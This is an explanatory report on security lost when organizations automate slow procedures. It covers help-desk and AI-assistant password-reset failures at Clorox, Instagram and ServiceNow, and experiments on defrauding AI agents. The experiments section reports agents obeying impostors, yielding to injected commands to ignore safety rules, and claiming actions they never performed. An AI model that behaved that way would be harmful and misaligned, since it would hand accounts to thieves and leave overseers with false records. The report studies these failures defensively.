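# Security holes opened by cost-saving automation in organizations that deploy AI agents

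## How slow and awkward steps protect an organization

Many procedures in organizations are slow. An employee who forgets a password waits on hold for the help desk. A supplier with a new bank account fills in a form and waits a week for a reply. A new hire has to show a passport at an office before getting a laptop. Such steps cost money and annoy people, so managers try to shorten or remove them, and AI has made that much easier. But some of these steps also keep thieves out, sometimes without anyone having planned it, and an organization that automates one to save money can lose that protection.

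*Friction* is the time, effort, waiting or human contact that a process requires of its users, such as twenty minutes on hold with a help desk. A *control* is a step designed to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a second signature on a large payment. An *unintended control* is a step that protects although nobody designed it to. For example, a rental agency may hand over keys only at its counter because the keys are kept there, but this also means that anyone renting under a false name has to show their face. An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems as well as answering questions. A shop's chatbot is an agent if it looks up orders and sends refunds, but not if it only explains the refund policy.

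Many slow or awkward steps protect nothing, such as typing the same address into three forms, and some controls cause no friction, such as a log of who opened which file. Problems arise when a slow step does protect the organization and nobody has noticed, partly because nobody records the attacks that a queue deterred.

### Six ways a step can stop an attacker

An awkward step protects an organization most obviously by making each attack take more money and time and carry more risk of being caught. *Desirable Inefficiency*, by Ohm and Frankle, recounts a 1992 proposal by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor to use this effect against junk email. Before a mail server accepted a message, the sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle. Somebody who sends a few dozen emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer who sends thousands a minute would go out of business.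 Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton criticized the scheme in a 2004 paper titled "'Proof of Work' Proves Not to Work". One evident difficulty is that a spammer can send mail through other people's hijacked computers, which then solve the puzzles, so the burden doesn't fall on the spammer it was meant to deter.

A delay can take away an attacker's speed advantage. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends all its trading messages through 38 miles of coiled fiber-optic cable, which slows each one by 350 microseconds. It added the delay because some traders would spot part of a large order on one exchange, buy on the others before the rest of the order arrived, and profit as the price rose. With the coil in place, a fast trader learns of a purchase on IEX only after the rest of the order has reached the other exchanges. This works without inspecting messages or identifying traders. The traders it hurts,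 who paid a good deal for their faster access, call the delay unfair.

A person who handles a request may also notice something that nobody asked them to look for. In early 2016 thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York almost three dozen orders to pay out money that it held for Bangladesh's central bank. Four of the transfers, worth about $81 million, went through to the Philippines. The next was for $20 million to a non-profit in Sri Lanka, and the thieves had written "fandation" for "foundation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, asked the Bangladeshi central bank about it, and the central bank stopped it, according to Fortune (2016). The receiving bank in Sri Lanka had also queried the payment, because the sum looked too large for the country. Deutsche Bank declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell whether a clerk or a program first caught the misspelling.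 Either way, the protection depended on luck, because the payment might have gone through if the thieves had spelled the word correctly.

Requiring a second person's consent means the attacker has to succeed twice. This matters most against social engineering, which is getting access by deceiving whoever can grant it rather than by breaking software. Suppose a con works on one payments clerk in ten. If a colleague has to release the payment and judges it independently, the con works on the pair one time in a hundred. If the colleague releases whatever the clerk has entered, the odds stay at one in ten. Access to computer systems often requires a second person's agreement too. AppSec Council's *In Defense of Friction*, an essay from a newsletter on securing an organization's own software, lists these access approvals first among its examples of useful friction.

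Some steps require a person to be physically present, or to answer through a different channel from the one the request came in on. A thief who must collect a replacement badge at the front desk has to travel there, face a receptionist and risk arrest, once for every badge. A caller on another continent cannot collect one at all. A separate channel gives some of the same protection from a distance. The thieves in the Bangladesh case had the central bank's codes, so their orders looked genuine to anyone who checked only the orders. Deutsche Bank's question went to the account's real owner, so posing as the owner did not help the thieves.

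Finally, a step can limit volume. Ohm and Frankle reproduce the schedule that Apple used for iPhones at the time. The first four wrong passcodes cause no delay, the fifth causes a wait of one minute, the sixth five minutes, the seventh and eighth fifteen minutes each, and the ninth an hour. An owner may also set the phone to erase itself after ten wrong codes. A forgetful owner usually gets the code right in a few tries and so faces little or no delay. With the erase setting on, a thief guessing at random gets ten tries at a four-digit code with 10,000 possibilities, a one-in-a-thousand chance, and has to wait 96 minutes to use them all. The schedule and the erase setting protect the phone by restricting the number of guesses, since each guess is as likely to be right as it would be without them.

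### When an attack pays

Managers who review a security check tend to ask about its catch rate, the share of harmful requests that it stops. A thief has a different question in mind, which is whether the next attempt is worth making. Write *p* for the chance that one attempt succeeds, *V* for the value of a success and *c* for the cost per attempt. On average an attempt brings in *p* times *V*, so an attack pays when

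*pV* > *c*

Suppose a help desk questions callers well enough that an impostor gets through 2% of the time, and a stolen account is worth $500. Each call is then worth an average of 0.02 × $500 = $10 to a thief. If a call takes $15 worth of the thief's time, the thief loses an average of $5 per call and will eventually stop. Now suppose the organization moves the same questions to a chat window, where an AI agent asks them and judges the answers exactly as well as the staff did. The thief can write a script that makes each attempt for ten cents. An attempt is still worth $10 on average, so the attack is now profitable.

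| | By telephone | By chat |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $15 | $0.10 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2% |
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Accounts stolen | 200 | 200 |
| Value of the accounts | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of all attempts | $150,000 | $1,000 |
| Result for the thief | loss of $50,000 | gain of $99,000 |

The check is as accurate as before, turning away 98 of every 100 impostors in both columns, so an auditor who compared the catch rates would find nothing wrong. But no sensible thief would carry out the attack in the telephone column, while any thief with a script would carry out the one in the chat column. Account recovery, the process by which someone locked out of an account proves ownership and gets back in, also relies on a check to protect something worth stealing, and the Instagram account thefts took place through it.

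Restoring the old deterrence through accuracy alone would be expensive. At ten cents an attempt, the attack becomes unprofitable only when *p* falls below *c*/*V* = 0.10/500, or one success in 5,000. The check would have to cut the thief's success rate a hundredfold. Limiting the number of attempts is cheaper and more effective. The thief's total gain is the number of attempts multiplied by (*pV* − *c*), so a limit of 100 attempts leaves the thief with two stolen accounts and a gain of $990 on average.

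By the same calculation, the telephone queue did almost nothing to protect the owners of valuable accounts. At $15 a call and a 2% chance of success, a call is profitable on average once the account is worth more than $750. A thief targeting a $50,000 account would have been willing to wait on hold far longer. Friction of this kind screens out bulk theft of ordinary accounts, but the safety of valuable ones depends on how good the check is.

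These figures leave out two things that would widen the gap between telephone and chat. The $15 covers only the caller's time and not the risk of being caught, which a voice on a recorded line probably raises. Real thieves also do not know *p* in advance. They find it out by trying, and at ten cents a try they can afford to keep rewording the request until something works, which would raise *p* above 2%.

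### When a delay protects

Waiting by itself stops nobody. A fraudulent transfer that sits in a queue for a week and then goes through has cost the thief a week. The security writer Winn Schwartau, in *Time-based security explained* (1998), and then in the book *Time Based Security* (1999), gave a rule for when time helps the defender. Protection time, *P*, is how long an attacker needs to get through. Detection time, *D*, is how long the defender needs to notice, and response time, *R*, how long the defender needs to do something about it. The defender is safe when

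*P* > *D* + *R*

Schwartau explains it with a jewelry store. A plate glass window doesn't delay a robber with a hammer, so *P* is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive. The store is open to them for 121 seconds, and the owner needs to know how much they can carry off in that time. The same calculation for a computer network gives a worse result than most administrators expect. Detecting an intruder might take ten seconds, but then the system has to alert someone (two minutes), and that person has to get to a keyboard (five) and fix the problem (two more), which gives the intruder nine minutes and ten seconds. Schwartau admits that five minutes is optimistic, given lunch hours, weekends and people on airplanes.

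ILTA (2025), a legal technology association, was still teaching the rule in its quarterly magazine, using a bank as the example. If the alarm takes two minutes to alert the police and the police take five to respond, whatever protects the money has to hold for more than seven minutes.

The rule also applies to office procedures. A common fraud is to write to a company in the name of one of its suppliers and ask it to pay future invoices into a new account. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a change of bank details used to take five days because the form sat in a tray until somebody in accounts got to it. Meanwhile, the company sent a routine notice of the change to the address it already had for the supplier. The real supplier read the notice after two days and complained, and accounts needed another day to find the form and discard it. *P* was five days and *D* + *R* was three,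 so the company stopped the fraud two days before the change would have gone through. An AI agent then takes over the task and updates the record within a minute, and the payment run goes out eight hours later. The notice and the complaints procedure haven't changed, so *D* + *R* is still three days, and the money leaves 64 hours before the company could have stopped it.

If the company had never sent the notice, the five-day delay would have been useless, because nobody would have learned of the change until an unpaid supplier telephoned weeks later. A delay helps only if someone is watching for fraud while it lasts. Thieves know this and time their attacks accordingly. Those who raided Bangladesh's central bank exploited the mismatch between the working weeks of New York and Bangladesh, according to ABA Journal's *Apparent cyberthieves used Bangladesh bank codes to get $100M*. In Schwartau's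 terms, they struck when detection and response were both at their slowest.

Protection time can also collapse while the organization itself changes nothing. When a software maker publishes a fix, the fix shows attackers where the hole was, and every customer who has not yet installed it remains exposed. Turning a fix into a working attack used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks for each bug. Anthropic, the AI developer, reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview now does this work without help. Given a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, the model picked 40 as promising and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. One attack took half a day and cost under $1,000; a harder one took less than a day and cost under $2,000. No one had planned the delay that once protected customers. It existed because the work was difficult,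 and many organizations had set their update schedules as if it would last. Anthropic advises them to install fixes faster, which means shortening *R* in the formula now that *P* has collapsed.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers had been building delays and puzzles into systems for decades before Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Jonathan Frankle, then a doctoral student in computer science at MIT, named the practice *desirable inefficiency* in 2018. Such a system solves both a basic problem that a machine can judge, such as whether an email arrived intact, and an enhanced problem that takes human judgment, such as whether the email was welcome. To solve the enhanced problem, it uses more time, energy or space than the basic one needs. A phone that only had to open for the right code could let people guess as fast as they can type. Phones instead enforce a wait after wrong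 guesses, to keep out thieves while still admitting owners who misremember their codes.

Ohm and Frankle expect economists to object that the delay is not inefficient, because it is the efficient way to solve the larger problem. They still call it inefficient because a programmer who first meets such a system feels an urge to remove the delay. The economists' view is more useful to an organization cutting its budget. Whoever calculates the savings from automating a help desk usually weighs its cost only against the basic problem of getting employees back to work. If the calculation should also include keeping impostors out, the old desk may have been reasonably priced.

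The paper is good authority for the claim that slowness can protect, but not for the claim that unintended slowness does. Ohm and Frankle confine their definition to digital systems and treat speed bumps and stop signs as forerunners. Their examples are also deliberate, down to the exact length of IEX's cable. A telephone queue that exists because the company employs too few people is neither digital nor deliberate, so it falls outside their definition.

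Ohm and Frankle draw on an earlier legal essay, Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), which describes latent structural constraints. These are the effort and expense that arise from the state of technology and make some conduct too difficult for people to engage in widely. A fence is an explicit structural constraint because someone built it to keep people out. The effort of searching through scattered paper records was a latent one. Nobody created it to protect privacy, but it kept most people's lives private while it lasted. Surden concludes that lawmakers overlook such protections because no statute mentions them. He also concludes that they can disappear suddenly when a new technology reduces the effort or expense, so it is worth identifying them before the technology becomes widespread.

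Surden's idea of latent constraints is the closest forerunner of the unintended control. Surden was writing about privacy and legislation, so applying the idea to companies and thieves is an analogy, though the ten-cent chat attempt is a clear case of a technology that lowers costs. Surden also gives a reason not to miss latent constraints, which is that they are crude and stop harmless conduct along with the harmful kind. Waiting on hold deterred many honest employees as well as the thief. A deliberate replacement can be better targeted, and Ohm and Frankle argue that it can also match the old barrier closely, because designers can adjust a deliberate delay but nobody could adjust an accidental one.

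### A defect or a tool

People who run security teams disagree about the value of friction. Joshua Scott, a chief information security officer, argues in *Friction Is a Bug* (2026) that a team should treat friction like a software defect and file it, prioritize it and fix it. He says most security people tolerate slow approvals and redundant reviews because they assume that more friction means more security. Past a certain point, in his view, it means less, because people whom the security team keeps refusing find their own way to do the work. The control then still exists on paper, but the team no longer knows what is going on.

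Scott's slogan is "guardrails instead of gates", and his best example concerns code repositories, the shared folders in which programmers keep a project. Engineers at his company were supposed to update a page and notify security whenever they created one, but they forgot, and security found out much later, sometimes under the pressure of an audit. *Security creates work. Let's stop* (Scott, 2026) describes a tool that detects each new repository and opens a ticket automatically. Engineers now have less to do, and security learns about new repositories sooner. Removing the manual step made the process safer, and it is hard to see what an attacker could gain from the change.

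He wants to keep some barriers. Requests for unauthorized access to customer data are still flatly refused. He also warns that automating a bad process only makes it cheaper to run: "Broken processes plus AI equals faster broken processes." As of April 2026, his team had released no AI agents, only conventional automation with fixed rules, and a person still made the final decision.

Kürtz (2026), in *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations*, brings together theories of why employees do or do not behave securely, and treats ease of use as one cause because people bypass awkward controls. Kürtz suspects that AI agents will do something similar. An agent searching the web might rely on a malicious page because its text is clean and freely accessible, and pass over a legitimate page behind a login or a puzzle meant to keep out bots. No experiment supports this conjecture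 so far, but if it is right, logins and puzzles that protect good information could steer agents toward bad information.

AppSec Council argues that friction is useful because it makes people stop and think about a decision while they can still change it. The essay's main example is threat modeling, a session in which engineers and security staff work out how someone might attack a design before the company builds it. An AI agent can now read the design documents and draft the list of threats. AppSec Council welcomes this, but sees much of the value of threat modeling in the two teams' argument about how much risk to accept, and in the pause that argument forces. Without the discussion, an engineer may read the finished list and ship the product anyway. AppSec Council therefore recommends that agents take over the forms and information gathering while people keep the discussion, above all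 for complex or historically insecure products.

Scott and AppSec Council agree more than their titles suggest, since both would let software handle the paperwork. But Scott sees waiting as a burden on whoever has to wait, while AppSec Council thinks the wait itself may be what protects the organization. Neither offers measurements. Scott relies on some thirty years of experience, and AppSec Council on a plausible account of how people make decisions.

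Scott's argument is strongest for colleagues who can avoid the slow step, such as an engineer who is tired of approvals and can start a project without telling anyone. It is much weaker for a stranger trying to get into someone else's account. The stranger can't avoid the help desk, so making the process there slow and annoying helps protect the account.

Both writers are also discussing friction that a security team created and could explain. Before Scott's team introduces a new requirement, its members ask whether they themselves would find it annoying, confusing or pointless, and if so they start again. This is a sound test for new requirements, but applied to old steps it would mark nearly every unintended control for removal. Nobody can name a protective purpose for a step that protects by accident, so it looks pointless to the people who run it.

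## Password resets, from human help desks to AI support agents

Some accounts use *two-factor authentication*, which requires a password and a second proof, such as a code sent to a phone or a physical security key. This stops a thief who has stolen only the password. But people forget passwords and lose phones, so every organization also needs a way to let in those who cannot pass its normal checks. Whoever runs account recovery has to tell an owner who has lost the proofs from a stranger who never had them. A stranger who passes for the owner gets a new password, and sometimes a new second factor, however strong the old ones were.

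In *Payroll pirates target help desks to siphon employee paychecks*, Okta, which sells login software, describes a group that phones corporate help desks, poses as a real employee, and asks for a password reset in order to divert that person's wages. The calls probably work fairly often, since one paycheck is a small sum for the effort.

### Clorox and its outsourced help desk

In July 2025 Clorox, the American bleach maker, sued Cognizant, an IT services company that had run its employee help desk for more than a decade. Clorox is seeking $380 million plus punitive damages for an attack in August 2023 that forced it to pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. The account of the help-desk calls below is Clorox's, taken from its complaint as reported in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*.

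Clorox says it had given Cognizant a written procedure. From January 2023 the help desk had to use MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was down, the help desk worker had to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. After a reset, the worker had to email both the employee and the manager.

On August 11, 2023, a caller posing as a Clorox employee asked the help desk for a new password to the company's login system. The desk worker supplied one, along with a password for the company's private network, without using MyID, asking for a manager's name or sending either email. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* quotes one of the transcripts. When the caller explains that it is impossible to connect without a password, the worker replies, "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?" The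 desk also reset the second factor twice and changed the phone number that received the account's login codes. The intruder used that account to identify a colleague in IT security, then gained access to the colleague's account, which had much wider powers, with two more calls. Two-factor authentication protected neither account because the desk reset it on request.

The missing emails may have mattered more than the missing questions. A caller who had done some research could probably have named the employee's manager, but an email sent after the first reset would have reached the manager, whom the caller did not control. Clorox says it spotted the intruder within three hours. In Schwartau's terms, the emails were meant to shorten detection time, and a manager who read one and asked the employee about it might have cut those hours to minutes.

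Clorox puts the cost of repairs at $49 million and attributes most of the rest of its claim to products it could not ship. It has since recovered $100 million from insurers. Cognizant disputes the blame. Its spokesperson said that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity, which the spokesperson called "inept". Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist who is not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgment would require the full transcripts, since the complaint contains only parts of three. But she added that if the callers only had to ask, it was negligence and "not social engineering".

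In March 2026, a California state judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed, as Atkins reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (2026). Clorox had argued that Cognizant deliberately misled it into believing that the help desk's staff were trained in its procedures, according to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider victim Clorox sues helpdesk provider*. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists the other claims as breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and gross negligence.

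The contract, signed in 2013, capped what Cognizant could owe, but the cap did not cover gross negligence. The size of any award may therefore depend on how serious a lapse a careless password reset is. The judge treated resets as a critical security function rather than low-level administrative work, according to *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a commentary on the ruling by the law firm Hunton. Hunton also notes that the case is still at the pleading stage, when a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support the claims. The court has made no finding about what happened on the calls.

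The same disagreement arises in any plan to automate a help desk. An organization that budgets for password resets as clerical work will look for the cheapest way to do them and judge the result by how quickly employees get back to work.

Clorox's experience is a poor argument for human help desks. If the complaint is accurate, the desk had a person on every call, a written procedure and weekly meetings about the rules, yet a stranger got what they wanted on every call the complaint describes. The procedure worked only if the worker remembered it and bothered to follow it. Apparently no software blocked a password reset until someone had verified the caller's identity. The telephone did limit the scale of the attack, because each reset took a live conversation. The intruder got two accounts in about five calls, which was enough because one of them was so valuable, but nobody could have taken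 twenty thousand accounts that way.

### Why Meta gave an AI assistant the power to reset passwords

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a different support problem, which was mostly that users struggled to get help at all. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the company conceded that support "hasn't always met expectations". Krebs on Security (2026), a site that covers computer crime, quoted the security blog Cybersecguru as saying that recovering a locked account, especially a valuable one, could take weeks of correspondence with an automated ticketing system.

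Meta therefore began testing an AI support assistant in December 2025, and the next March released it in every country where the company's AI was available (Meta, 2026). The only reasons it gave were about service, namely that the assistant would work around the clock, typically reply in under five seconds, and settle problems "from start to finish". The assistant could reset passwords as well as explain how to do so, which makes it an AI agent. Meta's *Customer support* page lists password resets as available on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram, though by March Meta had begun offering the assistant to some people in the United States and Canada who were locked out of either service.

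In its March announcement, Meta also promised to rely less on outside vendors, but that promise was about reviewing posts that break its rules. Meta did not say that the assistant replaced support staff, and if Cybersecguru is right, much of what it replaced was slower software.

Meta had evidence that its changes to account recovery were helping. It said that during 2025 the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the United States and Canada, and new hacks fell by more than 30% worldwide. The relative figure doesn't show how many owners recovered their accounts, since a rise from 20% to 26% is a 30% relative increase, and so is a rise from 60% to 78%. A higher success rate also doesn't show that recovery is safer, because loosening the checks refuses fewer owners but admits more impostors. To know whether a faster process is also safe, a company has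 to count both kinds of error, and it can't rely on impostors to report themselves.

### The Instagram thefts

On May 31, 2026, Meta discovered that outsiders were using an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, gives the company's account of the cause. Meta calls the tool High Touch Support in the letter, while reporters identified it as the AI support assistant. People locked out of Instagram could use it to request, among other things, an emailed link for setting a new password.

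If such a link goes to the address the service already holds, clicking it shows that the person asking is probably the account's owner, because only someone who can open that mailbox can use the link. Deutsche Bank's question to Bangladesh's central bank worked in the same way. If the person asking can choose the address, the link shows only that they can read their own email.

Meta's system was supposed to refuse a request if the address in it differed from the one on the account. It did not compare the two properly, and sent the password reset link to addresses that had no connection to the account. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in.

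The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and date the breach from April 17. Meta discovered the thefts 44 days later, on May 31. That averages about 460 accounts a day, but nobody has published daily figures, and the pace may have jumped on the last day, when instructions spread on Telegram.

Meta's total counts users whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta described Nebraska's share, 37 users, as an upper bound because some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts. The total is presumably also an upper bound on break-ins, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security) gives it as "at least" 20,225. The total does not measure attempts, because it leaves out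 users whose password the thieves changed but whose second factor kept them out.

Two-factor authentication worked here because the tool could replace a password but not the second factor. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who published a video of the method said it failed on every account with a second factor switched on. Even a code by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have been enough. But at Clorox, the help desk would allegedly reset the second factor for anyone who asked, so it gave no protection. Two-factor authentication protects an account against a faulty recovery process only if that process cannot change the second factor. Instagram also leaves the choice to its users, many of whom had understandably declined an extra step at every login.

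Many of the stolen accounts must have been ordinary, but some were prominent. The thieves put pro-Iranian images on the Obama-era White House account and on that of the Space Force's highest-ranking enlisted member, and claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Weeks of exchanging support tickets would hardly have deterred thieves from pursuing such valuable accounts. That delay may well have mattered for the thousands of others, because an AI tool that answers in seconds, at any hour and in any number of conversations at once, lets thieves make each attempt with almost no time or effort.

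That inference is reasonable but unproven. Meta has not published how many impostors got through its old ticketing system, and the failure it describes was in a control built to compare two email addresses. A slow process with the same fault would also have lost accounts, though probably fewer in 44 days, and an owner who received a warning might have had time to object.

On the day of the discovery, Meta switched the tool off, removed the faulty code and cancelled every reset link issued through that code. It then required affected users to verify their identity before logging in again and told them to set new passwords. Meta says it will make sure the system checks the email address before starting any reset before it brings the tool back, and that it is reviewing similar recovery processes on its other services. These measures fix the missing email check, but the letter does not mention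 a waiting period, a warning to the address on record, or a person to whom a victim could appeal.

*AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, reports that people who lost their accounts said they could not reach a human being and that the AI assistant had become the only support channel. NSFOCUS gives no names or numbers, so it is impossible to say how many people this affected, but the report fits long-standing complaints about Instagram's support. The lack of human support makes the theft worse in a way that a count of stolen accounts does not capture, because owners who notice the theft at once gain nothing if they have nobody to tell.

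Meta had said in March that people would keep a key role in its riskiest decisions, such as appeals against the disabling of an account and reports to the police. It made that promise about enforcing its content rules, and did not mention handing an account to someone who claims to own it.

### Did the thieves trick the bot?

Most press reports described the thefts as a deception. Krebs on Security wrote of instructions for "how to trick" the assistant, and described a video in which an attacker asks it to link a new email address to someone else's account and it complies. According to NSFOCUS, the attackers exploited no software vulnerability. They only had to claim that they owned an account, and the assistant changed its recovery address. NSFOCUS attributes this to language models themselves, which it says are built to satisfy requests and not to question them. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher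 at the telecommunications company Lumen, compared AI chatbots to human support staff, since both are eager to help and can be persuaded.

Meta gave the attorneys general a different explanation. It said that the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in "a separate code path" that should have rejected the address but did not.

Both sides agree that someone gave an address that did not belong to the account, and that the system sent the means of resetting the password there without requiring any proof. They disagree about whether a model made a bad judgment or passed an ordinary request to a program that failed to reject it.

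Meta's version is more likely, for three reasons. First, it comes from the only party that has seen the code, in a letter to law enforcement officials, where a false statement could have serious consequences. NSFOCUS cites only a news report and a blog post. Second, it fits how little persuasion the thieves needed. Nobody describes more than a plain request, so Reynolds's remark about Clorox, that asking is not social engineering, applies here too. Third, the only failures the hackers mentioned were on accounts with two-factor authentication. A model that thieves have to persuade tends to comply in some conversations and refuse in others, whereas a missing comparison fails every time.

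Meta has an interest in this answer, because a bug sounds easy to fix, while an assistant that people can trick would cast doubt on the whole product. Krebs and NSFOCUS both describe the assistant adding a new address to the account, but Meta's letter mentions only a link sent to the wrong place. Meta also does not explain whether the faulty code was older than the AI tool. If it was, the tool may have let anyone who could type a sentence exploit a neglected weakness. "Functioned as intended" is an odd defense, because Meta intended the tool to start password resets and relied on a single comparison in separate software to keep people out of other users' accounts.

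A more capable model might well have recognized the unfamiliar address as suspicious, but a simple check against the address on file would have rejected it every time, regardless of how the model interpreted the conversation. For that reason, security engineers generally prefer to enforce such checks outside the model.

### ServiceNow's virtual agent

A flaw in a corporate help-desk product shows the same weakness, this time with no dispute about trickery. Many companies run their internal support on ServiceNow's software, which includes a chatbot called Virtual Agent and AI agents that can carry out tasks. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni discovered that an outsider could use these products as any employee. ServiceNow acknowledges in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public entry for the flaw, that someone who had not logged in could impersonate a user and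 do whatever that user was entitled to do. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

ServiceNow's Virtual Agent did not verify which program sent a message or which employee wrote it. Outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams can pass an employee's messages to Virtual Agent, and they identify themselves with a secret that works like a password. According to TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn’t*, the secret was the same for every ServiceNow customer, so it could not prove that a message came from a program that a particular company had approved. Virtual Agent then identified the employee by email address alone, without requiring a password, a second factor or single sign-on, which lets employees log in once for all their programs.

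An email address shows only who someone claims to be. It appears on business cards, and a stranger can often guess it from a name and the company's website. Software at Instagram and ServiceNow nevertheless used an address where it needed proof of identity. Instagram's system accepted an address unconnected to the account, and ServiceNow's accepted a genuine address from someone who had not shown that it was theirs. ServiceNow's approach presumably added only modest convenience, by letting employees ask the help bot for something from a chat program they already had open.

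On October 30, 2025, ServiceNow installed a fix for most of the customers it hosts, and it published the flaw on January 12, 2026. It told CyberScoop that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before the fix. A researcher found it before any attacker is known to have done so. MITRE's entry includes an assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which also recorded no exploitation. But CISA judged that an attacker could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be total. A successful attacker could have gone through a list of employees at one company after another, at almost no cost per attempt.

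### Experiments on deceiving AI agents

The software around the model failed at ServiceNow and, according to Meta, at Instagram, so neither case shows whether an impostor can persuade an AI agent to ignore a rule it is supposed to enforce. Researchers have begun to test this directly, but mostly on personal assistants rather than support agents.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents their own email accounts, storage and control of a computer, and connected them to a chat server. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. In some cases they succeeded. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and in one case accepted someone impersonating the owner. In other cases the agents resisted. One turned down an attempt at social engineering, and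 another refused to help forge an email. The paper reports case studies without rates, so it shows that such failures occur in working systems but not how often. Its working definitions state that "displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority," a principle that also applies to human help desks.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures how often fraud succeeds against AI agents in a simulated world of more than thirty applications, including payment services, shops and a password manager. An AI agent manages the accounts of a fictional user, while another model, GPT-5.4, plays a fraudster who can only send messages. The fraudster poses as a relative or an official, starts with a small request, such as money for parking, and works up to larger ones. An attack succeeds if the agent sends money or gives up sensitive information. The 320 scripted frauds, half in Chinese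 and half in English, are divided into four levels of difficulty. At the first two levels, the agent can check the story, for example by calling a family member who will truthfully deny it. At the third level it has no way to check, and at the fourth an accomplice answers the call and confirms the lie.

The table gives results for some of the models on the 160 Chinese tasks. The middle column covers runs in which the fraudster's messages also contained commands to the software, such as an order to ignore its safety rules. The last column shows how many of the checkable points the agent checked in the runs without such commands.

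| Model | Attacks that succeeded | With added commands | Points checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 38.8% | 51.3% | 24.7% |

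Every model gave in to some of the fraudsters, and the fraudsters' success rates were higher in English, ranging from 38.8% to 94.4% across the ten models tested. The last column is the most relevant to account recovery. Without safety instructions or special training, no model checked even a third of what it could have, and the models that checked more were not consistently safer. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, yet three in four attacks on it succeeded. GPT-5.4 checked less than a third as much, and fewer than one in five succeeded. The safer models evidently resisted mainly by refusing requests. That is good enough for a personal assistant, which can turn away a stranger asking for money without much harm to its owner. But a help desk has to verify who is asking, which the models did poorly, because some of the people requesting a new password really have lost theirs.

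A support agent is also in a harder position than a personal assistant. A fraudster who contacts a personal assistant is someone other than its user, but an impostor at a help desk claims to be the person the agent is there to serve.

He and colleagues also counted how often an agent claimed to have done something that it had not done. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims over the 160 tasks and GPT-6 made 54. One agent reported that it had called the police when it had not used any tool to do so. Adding safety instructions to another model, GLM-5, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 61.8% to 36.9% but raised its false claims from 187 to 221. Shapira and colleagues also saw agents report that a task was complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. This is a serious fault for a help desk. When a worker at Clorox skipped a check, the recording of the call showed that nobody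 had asked the question, but an AI agent that writes "identity confirmed" in the log without confirming it leaves an auditor with a false record.

A few added instructions cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 from 29 in 160 to one. But even with those instructions, 45% of attacks succeeded when the fraudster added hidden commands. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, became safer when the commands appeared, and He and colleagues conclude that resisting deception and resisting hidden commands are separate abilities. Training also helped Qwen3-8B, a small model, whose failure rate fell by more than half after it practiced against an attacker that kept devising new frauds.

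The experiment's five measures don't count honest requests that an agent turned away, so an agent that refused everyone would get a perfect score for safety. GPT-5.4's best result, one success in 160 conversations, is still a high rate when a thief can try cheaply. In the earlier example of a help desk moved to chat, the attack became unprofitable only below one success in 5,000, and GPT-5.4's rate is about thirty times that. Even if every attack had failed, 160 conversations would be far too few to show a rate that low.

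## Remote hiring and customer sign-up without meeting anyone

*Onboarding* means admitting a new employee or customer, including checking their identity and issuing accounts, equipment or credit. A help desk has a record of the person a caller claims to be, but an organization onboarding a stranger has no old phone number or email address to check against. Onboarding used to require a visit to an office or bank branch, which gave a good deal of protection that nobody had planned.

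### What a visit used to establish

When a company hired in person, the manager who held the interview would notice if somebody else arrived on the first day. A clerk checked the physical passport. The IT department handed the laptop to the person the company had hired, and colleagues could see who used it. Only the passport check was intended as a security control. The interview was meant to judge ability, and IT handed over the laptop in person because the employee was there.

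| In person | What it established | The remote version |
|---|---|---|
| Interview at the office | The person who arrives is the person who did the interview | A video call, and later another one |
| Passport handed to a clerk | The document exists and the newcomer has it | Photographs, sometimes with a video call |
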